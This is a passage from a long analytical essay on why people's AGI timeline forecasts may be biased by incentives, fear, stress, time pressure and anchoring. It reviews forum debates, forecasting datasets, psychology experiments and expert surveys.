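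Hinton later shortened his estimate. According to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptic's post from December 2025, he predicted in 2023 that AGI would arrive in 5 to 20 years and repeated this in 2024 and 2025, each time with low confidence. The change could mean that a concern for respectability had kept his earlier estimate long, or that he was responding to better AI systems.

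Alexander also pointed out that most of the people he knew who promoted short timelines worked at nonprofits. A commenter replied that nonprofits and universities have incentives too, because they sell advice, and a technology with great promise and great dangers is good advertising for advisers. This gives them a stronger motive to call AI important than to call it imminent, since a think tank could advise on a slow transition for decades.

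Secrecy may push outsiders towards long timelines. Taylor said that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical case for early AGI convincing. A commenter pointed out that people who accept that case and think it dangerous to publish will therefore stay silent while sceptics write freely. A commenter who worked at MIRI compared the situation to the early discussion of nuclear weapons, when saying openly whether a bomb was possible would have had real downsides. Another commenter proposed a compromise in which people publish their probabilities and say what share of their reasoning they are withholding. Readers still couldn't check the withheld part, but they would know how much of the forecast they had to take on trust.

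In 2019, a commenter on the thread who described herself as working on useful applications of deep learning expected public opinion to swing from seeing AI as a cure for everything to wanting to ban it, with legitimate research losing its funding. She returned in 2025 and wrote that she had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic effects. The people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that others underrated it, so dismissing that claim because of their incentives would have been a mistake. She still thought some of them made bad arguments, and her correction concerned AI's usefulness, which doesn't settle when AGI will arrive.

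### Reasons to want AI to be far away

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, acknowledged in a LessWrong discussion that bias and selection push that community towards short timelines. But he suspected that the pressures towards long timelines are stronger overall, because people avoid ideas that seem weird, don't want to sound like crackpots and enjoy sounding like sober sceptics. He added that many know little about the history of technology. He said the balance differs from person to person, and he preferred to settle the question by examining the actual arguments about AI.

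Kokotajlo's list of pressures is plausible, and it includes the fear of looking foolish that Cotton-Barratt described in 2015. But he was defending his own side when he ranked them, and he offered no measurements. The ranking also depends on where someone works or lives. A civil servant may lose credibility with her colleagues if she predicts AGI by 2028, while someone who shares a house with AI safety researchers may lose it by predicting 2060.

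Believing in a long timeline is also comforting because it lets people keep their plans. People who expect AGI soon wonder whether to save for retirement or have children, while those who think it is fifty years away don't have to reconsider. The people with the most to lose from a short timeline may be those most committed to a long-term plan, such as a doctor halfway through her training. But short timelines offer comforts too. For example, someone who dislikes saving may welcome a reason not to.

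Money may also have favoured long timelines. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* makes the reverse of Taylor's funding argument. It alleges that Open Philanthropy and parts of the effective altruism movement had bad timelines that controlled grants, and that they promoted these beliefs at the expense of saner ones, and it invites readers to refute the charge. One reader replied that many prominent people had forecast AGI by 2027, and that if those dates proved much too early, the funder would deserve some credit for resisting them in its own forecasts. Both accusations could be true of different funders or different years. Agreement among grantees wouldn't show that money had distorted their reasoning, because a funder can also produce agreement by choosing people who already share its view.

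### Dread that looks for an object

The motives so far are mostly about gain or reputation. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) suggested that the motive might be fear. Valentine had joined the rationalist community around LessWrong in 2011. His parents had told him that every generation has its own terror of the world ending, and his father thought people were projecting a suppressed fear of death onto whatever danger seemed plausible.

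In Valentine's version, some people suffered a distress in infancy, so early that they have no words or memories for it, and he supposed that it affects how the whole world appears to them. In his account, they find a real danger and describe it in ever more terrible terms because they want someone to respond to their pain. Others with the same distress agree that things are terrible, which feels a little like being heard but doesn't comfort anyone, so the descriptions get worse. He compared the result to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to keep rising.

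He didn't claim to know that this was happening, and he thought AI posed a real problem. He argued that people who use a danger to express distress will describe it for effect and may be unable to see it accurately. He added that they will resist anyone who points this out, because they hear it as a denial of the danger. He admitted that people who were free of this distress might find it hard to prove that they were.

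The hypothesis has the same weakness Alexander found in Taylor's essay. One could just as easily say that sceptics suppress their fear of death by refusing to look at AI, and Valentine's account gives no way to tell which diagnosis is right. The hypothesis also predicts alarm whether timelines lengthen or shorten. Supporting it would require showing that someone's alarm does not fall when she gets good news she accepts as true.

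As a practical remedy, Valentine proposed that people carry on as they were, but stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if January 2028 came and the situation felt "basically like it does today". He compared this to a stop-loss order, an advance instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price. He expected people in 2028 to say that timelines had turned out a little longer but AGI was still just around the corner. They might also say that the warning in *AI 2027* had prevented the events it predicted, and he asked readers to work out beforehand how they would tell whether that was true or fear had distorted the forecast.

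The first reply objected to the date. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period and did not expect anything especially terrible by January 2028. The commenter suggested reassessing instead when companies can no longer scale up AI just by spending more and have to expand the world's production of computing hardware, at which point progress might slow markedly.

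Some arithmetic supports the objection. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by January 2028 gives a 90% chance that it won't, while a sceptic who says 1% gives a 99% chance that it won't. If it doesn't arrive by then, someone who began by trusting them equally should now place only about 52% of their trust in the sceptic. If the forecaster had said 50%, the figure would be about 66%.

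The objection has weakened somewhat since 2025, because some forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, have moved closer to the second case. But the project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a slowdown would bring back the problem Valentine raised. His test also relies on people's judgement of how the situation feels, even though he says their feelings have gone wrong. A list of observable events, written down in advance, would be a better test.

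The sceptic who wrote in December 2025 worried about two similar excuses. One, which he associated with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, is to reinterpret events so that the forecast still counts as correct. The other, which he associated with Elon Musk's promises of fully self-driving cars, is to move the date back each year. He noted that Metaculus's date for AGI had slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. He accepted that a moderate revision can be reasonable, but thought repeated revisions should make people re-examine their basic assumptions. Since then some forecasts, including Eli Lifland's, have moved earlier. The sceptic himself predicted that an AI investment bubble would burst but wouldn't say when, so he too can keep waiting for his forecast to come true.

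### Attempts to measure motive

Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed a testable motive in 2007. According to what he called the Maes-Garreau law, forecasters expect a transforming technology to arrive near the end of their own lives, which in the case of AI might be just in time to save them from death.

Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 257 predictions about AI, dating back to 1950, that had been gathered for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something Armstrong could convert into one. Among the 55 for which the forecaster's lifespan could be estimated, only 12 (22%) placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. *AI timeline predictions* had earlier reported 6 of 37 (16%), with 19 of the 37 forecasters expecting AI only after their own deaths.

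These figures count against the law, though 22% is hard to interpret without knowing how many matches would occur by chance. A 60-year-old who says "in twenty years" because it is a round number will happen to name a date close to her expected death. One could estimate this effect by shuffling the predictions among the forecasters many times and counting how often 12 or more match the forecaster's expected death.

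Age provides a better check, because if the hope of being rescued by AI influences predictions, a 70-year-old should predict AI sooner than a 30-year-old who can wait half a century. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted time to AI for the same predictions, which is almost zero. If that figure came from about 55 people, the true correlation could still lie between roughly −0.28 and 0.25, so a strong effect of age is unlikely but a weak one is possible. The result also does not rule out the influence of hopes unrelated to age, such as wanting to be working in the field when it succeeds.

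Armstrong and Sotala also examined a career motive for predicting that AI is about twenty years away. A forecaster who says this can claim that her work matters now, and she may have retired before anyone can prove her wrong. They found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. If journalists and amateurs favour the same timeframe as researchers, protecting a research career can't be the whole explanation.

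However, the comparison between experts and non-experts is weak evidence. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the finding of no difference between the two groups came from a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The preference for predicting AI in roughly twenty years still holds, because the total of 34 predictions out of 95 doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. The cause of that preference could be a motive, a liking for round numbers or something else.

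AI Impacts found that researchers who work specifically on AGI appear to expect it sooner than other AI researchers do. Having a stake in AGI could explain this if it shortens people's timelines, but people who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it, and AGI researchers may know more about the subject.

People who made public predictions also gave earlier dates than demographically similar people who answered surveys. A commenter on the earlier count had suggested that someone who thinks AI is near has more cause to talk about it. For example, the few public predictions from before 1980 gave early dates. But a survey by Michie in the 1970s, which covered about ten times as many people, suggested that most computer scientists expected human-level AI to take until after 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's collection counted that whole survey as a single prediction. Anyone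 who judged the field by its best-known forecasts would have thought it far more optimistic than it was.

During the dispute with Taylor, Alexander proposed asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. This survey would measure pressure on speech in both directions, which neither he nor Taylor had done. To learn whether the pressure also changes beliefs, researchers would have to follow the same people as they moved between employers. A forecaster whose timeline shortened when she joined an AI company might have seen new evidence there or gained a motive for believing that AI is near. If her timeline lengthened again after she left and sold her shares, and she had learned nothing new about AI, the shares would be the more likely explanation.

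### What a motive says about the truth of a belief

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within three years, and then the head of an AI company tells investors that it will happen. If he would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the listener should raise her estimate to about 27%. If he would say so 90% of the time either way, his statement carries no information and she should stay at 20%. Discovering his motive gives her no reason to go below 20% unless he is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

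Alexander made the same point against Taylor. He agreed that businesses are probably too optimistic about AI, but said this matters only to people who based their timelines on businesses' claims. In his view, those people should go back to what they would otherwise have believed, which could still be a short timeline.

A motive also matters less when a person gives her reasons. A reader can check a benchmark result or a calculation without knowing who paid for it, so Kokotajlo's preference for examining the arguments makes sense. He could still examine them unevenly, as the researcher did when she checked only the unwelcome papers. The remedy was to check the welcome papers just as hard, and a colleague with the opposite motive may be the best person to do it. Outsiders can't check the reasons of the organisation Taylor described while it keeps them secret. They have only its word, so they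 have to consider why it might want AGI to be near.

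## Experiments on time pressure, stress and fear

Experimenters can separate the effects of alarm from its causes by choosing at random whom to hurry or frighten. But the experiments are less realistic, because most participants have been students, the pressure usually lasts seconds or minutes, and little depends on the answers. Some well-known results have shrunk or vanished when other teams repeated the work.

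### What speed costs

Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the drift-diffusion model. Imagine someone choosing between two answers while noisy evidence comes in. She keeps a running total that starts at zero, rises when the evidence favours one answer and falls when it favours the other. She stops and answers when the total reaches a threshold, a, in either direction. On average the total drifts towards the right answer at a rate v, which is the strength of the evidence, while noise of size s pushes it about. Her chance of error is then

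error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2va/s²))

and her mean decision time is (a/v) × tanh(va/s²), where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1.

With v and s both equal to 1, a threshold of 1 gives an error rate of 12% and a mean time of 0.76 units. Halving the threshold to 0.5 raises the error rate to 27% and cuts the mean time by about 70%, to 0.23. Doubling it to 2 lowers the error rate to below 2% but raises the mean time to 1.93.

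A low threshold can be rational. Someone working through a long list of small questions, who gains a point for each right answer and loses one for each wrong answer, would collect points twice as fast with a threshold of 0.5 as with a threshold of 1. But if she loses five points for each wrong answer, she gains about 0.28 points per question at a threshold of 1 and loses about 0.61 at 0.5. A research group choosing its agenda for the next two years is probably closer to the case with the larger penalty.

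The model also distinguishes hurry from impairment. Suppose fear distracts someone so much that the evidence she takes in is half as strong, but she keeps her threshold at 1. Her error rate again rises from 12% to 27%, but she takes longer, 0.92 units instead of 0.76. A hurried person can recover her accuracy by slowing down to her old pace, whereas the distracted person has to take four times as long as she did when calm to recover hers.

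Haste also makes a head start matter more. Suppose the running total begins a quarter of a unit towards the wrong answer, perhaps because all her friends believe it. Errors rise from 12% to 21% at a threshold of 1, and from 27% to 54%, which is worse than chance, at a threshold of 0.5. If the head start is towards the right answer, the error rates are about 6.5% and 10%, so hurry does much less damage to people whose first hunches are good. Doctors and chess players get the practice and quick feedback that train such hunches, but AGI forecasters mostly don't, judging by Armstrong and Sotala's list of conditions for expertise.

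The model may not fully apply to AI forecasting, because it assumes that anyone who keeps looking can find more evidence. A forecaster who has read every benchmark result can't get a new one by thinking for another week. She can still check her reasoning or look for explanations she missed, but the experiments on first impressions suggest that people in a hurry skip these steps.

### Settling on the first answer

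In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) reported three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 women training as teachers. They studied three habits: giving too much weight to what one learns first about a person, judging people by ethnic stereotypes, and anchoring, in which a number someone has seen influences their later estimate. They treated all three as cases of "epistemic freezing", in which someone who has reached a judgement becomes less aware of plausible alternatives and of evidence against it. Psychologists later called the motive behind this the need for closure, or the wish for a definite answer.

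Time pressure strengthened all three habits, and expecting others to evaluate the judgement weakened them. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* reported three further experiments on first impressions. The experiments made participants afraid of being wrong in two ways: by making a mistake more harmful to the person being judged, and by leading participants to expect an evaluation. The results strongly confirmed the predictions each time.

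This is the most direct laboratory support for Salamon's worry that rushed people pass on claims they haven't examined, but it doesn't show that hurry leads people to alarming conclusions in particular. A hurried person sticks with whatever she thought first, so a rushed sceptic who forecasts 2060 should be as hard to persuade as a rushed believer who forecasts 2028. Anchoring should apply to calendar dates too, so a hurried forecaster should stay closer to whichever year she saw last.

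The experiments also suggest that telling forecasters someone will check their reasoning could help, because they should then consider more alternatives before they commit themselves. Kruglanski and Freund expected time pressure to make more difference when people feared evaluation than when they didn't, presumably because people who expect no scrutiny settle on an answer early even when they have time. If they were right, accountability helps most when people also have time to act on it. A researcher who learns two hours before a deadline that a colleague will grade her work may worry more without reasoning much better.

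It also matters who evaluates the forecasts. Psychologists have described an "acceptability heuristic", a tendency to give whatever judgement others will find acceptable. A forecaster who follows it can avoid criticism by naming the date her colleagues favour. To discourage this, the evaluator has to care more about the reasoning or the outcome than about the date. Scoring forecasts on questions that resolve within months ties evaluation to outcomes without requiring anybody to be impartial.

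### Judging by liking

When people can't think something through, they may rely on how they feel about it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, using ratings of hazards such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power. They reasoned that risk and benefit are probably positively correlated in the real world, since societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless. But people rate things they think are risky as having little benefit. If a general feeling of liking or dislike produces both ratings, giving people less time to think should strengthen this negative correlation.

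In one experiment, 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 hazards for risk and, separately, for benefit. Half had a clock on the screen that ran out after 5.2 seconds, when the computer began to beep. The others could take as long as they wanted. Students with the clock spent about 4.4 seconds on each rating and the others about 5.5, so the experiment tested the effect of having roughly one second less per rating.

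For each student, Finucane and colleagues correlated the risk ratings with the benefit ratings, leaving out cigarettes and solar power as extreme cases. The average correlation was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference fell just short of conventional significance, even on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The difference was larger when they correlated the ratings across students for each hazard separately. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and the correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 hazards. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

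The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because each group had only 26 to 28 students. The task also had no correct answers, so we can't say that time pressure made the students less accurate. Finucane and colleagues accepted that people could also have been using other strategies.

Their second experiment, which had no time limit, is better supported. They gave 213 students in Oregon short texts about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. After students read that nuclear power was fairly safe, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text had told them nothing about benefits. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022) and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived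 benefit. However, telling people that a technology had few benefits did not change how risky they thought it was.

So a reader who has just learned that AI is dangerous may lower her estimate of its benefits without any evidence about them. But an arrival date is neither a risk nor a benefit, so we can't use the result to predict whether dread would shorten or lengthen a timeline. The result applies more directly to plans, because someone who dislikes a policy might judge it both less useful and more dangerous than she would if she considered its usefulness and danger separately. A person weighing the loss from a mistaken bet on early AI needs to keep those two judgements separate.

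### Acute stress

To study stress itself, researchers usually give people a short unpleasant task, such as making a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of a stern panel. They then measure cortisol, a stress hormone, in saliva and test the participants' thinking. Shields and colleagues pooled many such experiments in a 2016 meta-analysis of executive function, the abilities people use to direct their thinking. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Dang, 2017) summarises the meta-analysis as finding that stress impaired working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. Stress also impaired cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or rules.

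Both losses would hinder a researcher. Comparing four explanations of a result takes working memory, though a researcher can support her memory by writing them down. Leaving a failing approach takes something like flexibility, but in the tests of flexibility people have to change rules within seconds. Salamon was talking about changing research direction after months of work, when pride and funding also get in the way.

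Stress also seemed to make people better at stopping themselves from making an automatic response, but worse at ignoring distracting information. Dang objected that the meta-analysis had put several of the tests in the wrong groups, so its conclusion about these two abilities might be misleading. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the grouping followed earlier research and that the literature did not strongly support Dang's alternative. The dispute does not affect the results on flexibility, but it slightly affects those on working memory, because Dang wanted to count one of the disputed tests as a measure of it.

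Individual experiments don't always show the average effect. *Physical Activity versus Psychological Stress* tested people's working memory right after 15 minutes of psychological stress or exercise, and again 35 minutes later. Cortisol rose by similar amounts after the stress and after vigorous exercise, but neither changed performance.

Starcke and Brand pooled 32 studies of stress and decision-making in 2016. According to *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, they found a significant effect only in tasks where chasing rewards and taking risks is a bad strategy. They offered two explanations. Stress may draw people's attention towards large immediate rewards and away from possible losses, or it may make people unsystematic, so that they choose before they have looked at all the options.

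These explanations predict different mistakes. If stress pulls people towards quick rewards, stressed researchers should tend to favour the same kind of project, one that promises fast, dramatic results. If stress makes them unsystematic, their choices should vary more from person to person, and averaging several people's judgements would remove much of the error. One could test this by giving a group the same shortlist of projects in a crisis week and again in a quiet one, then checking whether their choices shift in one direction or spread out.

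The studies behind these averages differ considerably. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists experiments in which stress made men bolder and women more cautious, others in which it made men more cautious, and others that found no difference between the sexes. Pabst, Brand and Wolf (2013), in *Stress effects on framed decisions*, found that the effect of stress on choices in a dice game depended on whether people were playing for gains or trying to avoid losses. Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014), in *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, had 75 people choose between lotteries for real money. Stress affected their willingness to gamble at known odds but not their dislike of unknown odds. AI forecasters face unknown odds, so the null result is more relevant to them.

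Some evidence suggests that stress can help. *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance* describes earlier studies in which stress made people more attentive and quicker to learn from feedback, and others in which it had the opposite effect. The benefit depends on quick feedback, which security teams get when dealing with an intrusion but AGI forecasters mostly lack.

*Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* found that stress impaired metacognitive accuracy, the degree to which a person's confidence separates her correct answers from her incorrect ones. Someone can lose this ability and still be well calibrated. Suppose she answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. When calm, she is 90% sure of 50 answers and gets 45 of them right, and is 50% sure of the other 50 and gets 25 right. Under stress she still gets 70 right but is 70% sure of every answer. She remains perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score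 worsens from 0.17 to 0.21 and she no longer knows which answers to recheck. That would undermine the usual defence of working fast, that one can go back later to the parts that felt doubtful.

### Fear and anger

Fear and anger are both negative emotions, but they seem to affect how people judge risk differently. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner reported that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates and avoided gambles, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and sought gambles out. They attributed this to fearful people's sense that events are uncertain and out of their control, and angry people's sense of certainty and control. They found the pattern both in people who were fearful or angry by temperament and in people whose emotions they had induced.

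Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the three experiments on temperament with 780 Americans recruited online. Peer reviewers had approved their plan before they collected data. The results supported the theory for optimism in general, about good events and about ambiguous events, but not for optimism about bad events or for the choice between a safe option and a gamble. Lu and colleagues left out the fourth original experiment, which had induced emotions, so their results can't show that fear causes pessimism.

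The raw correlations only partly fit the theory. In their manuscript, Lu and colleagues report a correlation with optimism of −0.39 for fear and −0.15 for anger, so angrier people were on the whole slightly more pessimistic. Anger and fear were themselves correlated at 0.54. These three correlations imply that, among people with the same level of fear, angrier ones were very slightly more optimistic, with a standardised weight of about 0.09. A study of how anger affects forecasts would therefore need to measure fear as well. To measure optimism, participants compared their own chances of events such as a heart attack with those of others of their age and sex, which is quite different from forecasting a technology.

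Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, combined 68 samples with 9,544 participants. On average, fear went with higher estimates of risk and less willingness to gamble, at a correlation of 0.22. A correlation of that size would put about two-thirds of a frightened group above the average level of caution in a calm group of equal size. Effects ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, and in a few studies fear went with significantly more risk taking.

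Two of their comparisons are relevant to people who have been alarmed for a long time. Among studies of choices, the average correlation was 0.31 when participants stood to win or lose something tangible and 0.14 when they didn't, which suggests that experiments with low stakes may understate the effect when a lot depends on the answer. But stronger fear did not produce larger effects. Across 53 comparisons, the difference in fear between two groups had almost no relation to the difference in their risk judgements. There is therefore no basis for scaling up the average result for a researcher who is more frightened than the students in these experiments.

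Wake and colleagues considered only fear unrelated to what people were judging, such as fear from a film clip shown before a gambling task. When such fear raises someone's estimate of the chance of a car accident, it is clearly a bias, because the film contained no information about cars. A researcher's fear of AI may come from evidence about AI, so its effect on her forecast is not clearly a bias. Fear from her private life gives a cleaner test, because if a frightening medical appointment makes her shorten her AI timeline, the fear has biased her judgement.

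Even the link with unrelated fear is absent from some large studies. Alempaki reports a series of experiments, with more than 1,900 participants in total, that tested whether thinking about a good or bad experience changes people's attitude to risk. They found no systematic effect and cast doubt on fear as the mechanism, although people who felt better in general did take more risks.

One experiment came closer to a real emergency than student laboratory studies do, because its participants had been living with a real threat for weeks. According to ScienceNOW (2003), Lerner, Fischhoff and colleagues measured fear and anger in a representative sample of 973 Americans a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. About two months after the attacks, they manipulated the same people's emotions, for example by asking what about the attacks made them most angry. The experiment could not show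 whose risk estimates were too high, because that depends on the actual risk.

AI forecasters have mixed emotions. Kokotajlo described both fear and anger in November 2026, and Lerner and Keltner's theory predicts that these should have pushed his estimates in opposite directions. Stress complicates the prediction further, because Starcke and Brand found that it encourages risk taking where it is unwise, while Wake and colleagues found that fear discourages risk taking. A critic can find an emotion in this literature to explain away either a bold forecast or a cautious one, so the explanation is worth little unless the critic named the emotion and the direction of its effect in advance.

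### Too little time, too little money

Some people who expect AGI soon feel short of time in the way that others feel short of money. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir argued in a 2012 paper that both shortages lead people to focus on the immediate shortage, neglect other things and borrow too much from the future. The Last Word on Nothing's *An Empirical Audit* describes the original idea as a claim that poverty alters how people allocate their attention. If the idea extends to deadlines that people believe they face, it would help explain the behaviour Salamon describes, in which researchers use up things they will need later.

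The wider literature that followed has replicated poorly. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, chose 20 studies that they could repeat online from 198 articles citing the 2012 paper. They fixed their methods in advance and used samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Only four of the 20 replications were statistically significant. The effect was smaller than in the original in 16 and pointed the other way in six. For 11 of the studies, the new results implied that the original had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect it reported.

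O'Donnell and colleagues (2022) later corrected the audit. Two of the 20 original results had not been significant, so the fair comparison is with 18. They also withdrew one replication because its materials differed from the original's, ran it again, and fixed some small errors that Shah and his co-authors had pointed out. One of these fixes changed an estimated correlation from 0.027 to 0.033. Shah and his co-authors also published a reply arguing that the audit mischaracterised the literature. FORRT's *Scarcity Frames Value*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the audit's failure to replicate one of their later studies and a subsequent successful replication.

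The four successful replications covered a narrow range. In three of them, participants were prompted to think about a shortage of money and then asked to make financial or consumer decisions. O'Donnell and colleagues concluded that reminders of scarcity had minimal influence on cognitive ability. Their participants imagined or remembered being short of something, or faced a shortage in an online task, and the researchers acknowledged that real poverty may have a much larger effect.

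The audit thus weakens the claim that a reminder of short timelines will impair a reader's thinking for the next half-hour, but it doesn't bear on whether living for years with too little time does so. The survey experiments that urgency research needs may also fail if they ask people to read or write about a shortage, because manipulations of that kind mostly failed.

### From a beeping clock to a believed date

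Time pressure depends on how much time a decision gets relative to how much it needs, so losing a second from a five-second rating may have more in common with a forecast for 2028 than it seems to. A student who takes 4.4 seconds over a rating that would otherwise take 5.5 has lost a fifth of her time. A researcher who has ten months for a problem that needs five years has lost five-sixths of hers, so she could be under more pressure than anyone in Finucane's experiment.

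Unlike the student, she can also sleep on a question, make notes, ask a colleague or split the work. These options should protect her against the lapses of memory and attention that acute stress produces. They protect her less against settling on a first answer too soon, because a person who thinks a question is closed has no reason to consult her notes. Of the laboratory effects, this premature closure is probably the most likely to last for months, though the experiments on it were far shorter.

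The results are also hard to extrapolate to experts, because the participants were mostly school pupils, students, trainee teachers and paid online volunteers, who were rarely judging anything they had studied. Experts may have better first hunches, in which case haste would harm their judgement less, as in the drift-diffusion example. But they also have more at stake in those hunches. Studies of professionals working under deadlines are a better guide to how experts respond than more experiments on undergraduates.

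The largest gap may be between an imposed deadline and one a person only believes in. The student's time ran out regardless of what she believed. A researcher who believes in short timelines has a range of possible dates in mind and decides for herself when to stop checking. Suppose another week of checking would raise her chance of being right from 73% to 88%, and her answer will be worthless if AGI arrives before she finishes. The extra week is worthwhile unless she thinks AGI has more than a 17% chance of arriving during it. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year, spread evenly over the 52 weeks, puts that chance at about 1%.

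## Anchoring on a date

Kruglanski and Freund found that people in a hurry stay closer to a number they have just seen. In AI forecasting that number is often a year, and 2027 has been one of the best known since the scenario *AI 2027* came out in 2025. If forecasters shift their estimates towards a famous year, they may come to agree for reasons unrelated to evidence. People can also fixate on a date without changing their estimate, by planning only for AGI to arrive in their median year.

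### How strongly a number pulls

Jacowitz and Kahneman measured anchoring in a 1995 experiment that *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises. They asked 53 students at Berkeley to estimate 15 quantities and used the answers to pick a low and a high number for each. Another 103 students first judged whether the true figure was higher or lower than one of these numbers, then gave their own estimate. Their estimates moved towards the number they had been shown on all 15 questions.

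Psychologists measure the strength of anchoring by dividing the gap between two groups' estimates by the gap between the anchors they saw. This index is 0 if people ignore the anchors and 1 if they copy them. Suppose forecasters who have just considered the year 2027 give a median estimate of 2034, while others who have just considered 2047 give 2044. The estimates are 10 years apart and the anchors are 20 years apart, so the index is 0.5.

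The basic effect replicates well. In Many Labs 1, dozens of teams repeated well-known psychology experiments. They found anchoring on all four of the Jacowitz and Kahneman questions they used, including the height of Mount Everest and the distance from San Francisco to New York. *Privacy-preserving Meta-analysis through Low-Rank Basis Hunting* (2026) describes these tests.

It is harder to say how much of the effect is a mistake. In *Fooling with facts* (2019), an online experiment that collected 13,000 predictions, people moved to roughly 60% of the size of the anchor, and very extreme anchors had less influence. But the anchors were usually hints about how large the quantity had been in the past, so it made sense to use them. A year named by a well-informed forecaster is also evidence, so a reader who moves towards it is biased only if she moves further than the evidence justifies.

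People can also abandon an initial number when they have a clear reason to. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) reports a randomised trial in which reviewers scored a paper and later revised their scores. If they had anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have been lower than those of a control group. However, a randomly chosen control reviewer gave the higher overall score in about 50.5% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. This is mildly encouraging for forecasters who have to abandon their own old estimates, though a null result from one trial can't rule out a small effect.

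### Experts who estimate how long work will take

Software developers resemble AI forecasters more than students guessing about mountains do, because developers regularly estimate how long difficult technical work will take. In *The Impact of Customer Expectation on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2004) studied how knowing what a client expects affects developers' estimates. Slides from Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, give the results of an experiment on the same subject.

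The experimenters told one group of software professionals that the client thought 1,000 hours was reasonable for a system, and told another group that he thought 50 hours was reasonable. They also told both groups that he knew very little about the work and that his expectation should not influence their estimates. A control group heard nothing about the client's expectation.

The control group's average estimate was 456 hours. The group that heard 1,000 said 555, and the group that heard 50 said 99, so the index is (555 − 99)/(1,000 − 50), or 0.48. The low number moved the average 88% of the way from the control group's estimate to the client's figure, compared with 18% for the high number. If estimates of dates follow the same pattern, a famous early date would distort timelines more than a famous late one. But one experiment about hours of programming is weak evidence for that, and some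 professionals may have taken the client's 50 hours as a hint that he wanted something simpler.

None of the professionals thought the client's figure had affected them much, and most said it hadn't affected them at all. We would therefore learn very little by asking AI forecasters whether the year 2027 has influenced them.

Aranda (2005) also found in a thesis experiment that anchors change software estimates. Science Norway reported on a doctoral thesis in which a time frame suggested by a boss or client made estimates less realistic, whether it was too short or too long. A previous task can act as an anchor too. In an experiment with 56 professionals at one company, those who had just estimated a small task gave lower estimates for a medium-sized one than those who had just estimated a large task. The experimenters repeated the experiment with 17 people at a second company.

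However, laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much this matters in real work. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Aranda, 2011) reviews a field experiment in which Jørgensen and Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies from various countries to estimate the same five projects. Some of the companies, chosen at random, received irrelevant or misleading information, which changed their estimates much less than similar information had in the laboratory.

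The remedy for anchoring depends on its cause. Estimators might be unable to ignore a number they have been given, or they might want to please the person who gave it, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2012), a website that reviews software research. Jørgensen and Grimstad ran an experiment with hundreds of paid developers to find out which. They proposed that people who define themselves more through their relationships look harder for indirect messages and care more about giving acceptable answers. Anonymous forecasts should help if AI forecasters are trying to agree with their colleagues, but if they can't ignore a number, they would do better to write down their own estimate before looking at anyone else's.

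### How the question changes the year

The survey AI Impacts published in September 2026 shows how much the date an expert gives can depend on the question. Respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) decades before the automation of every occupation. Figures from Portfolio and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) show that the gap was even wider in the previous two rounds.

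| Survey taken | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | All occupations, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |

In the first survey (2016), 352 researchers put HLMI at 2061. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives their median answer for full automation of labour as 100 years away, or about 2116. The 2116 date is a median of individual answers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the dates in the table.

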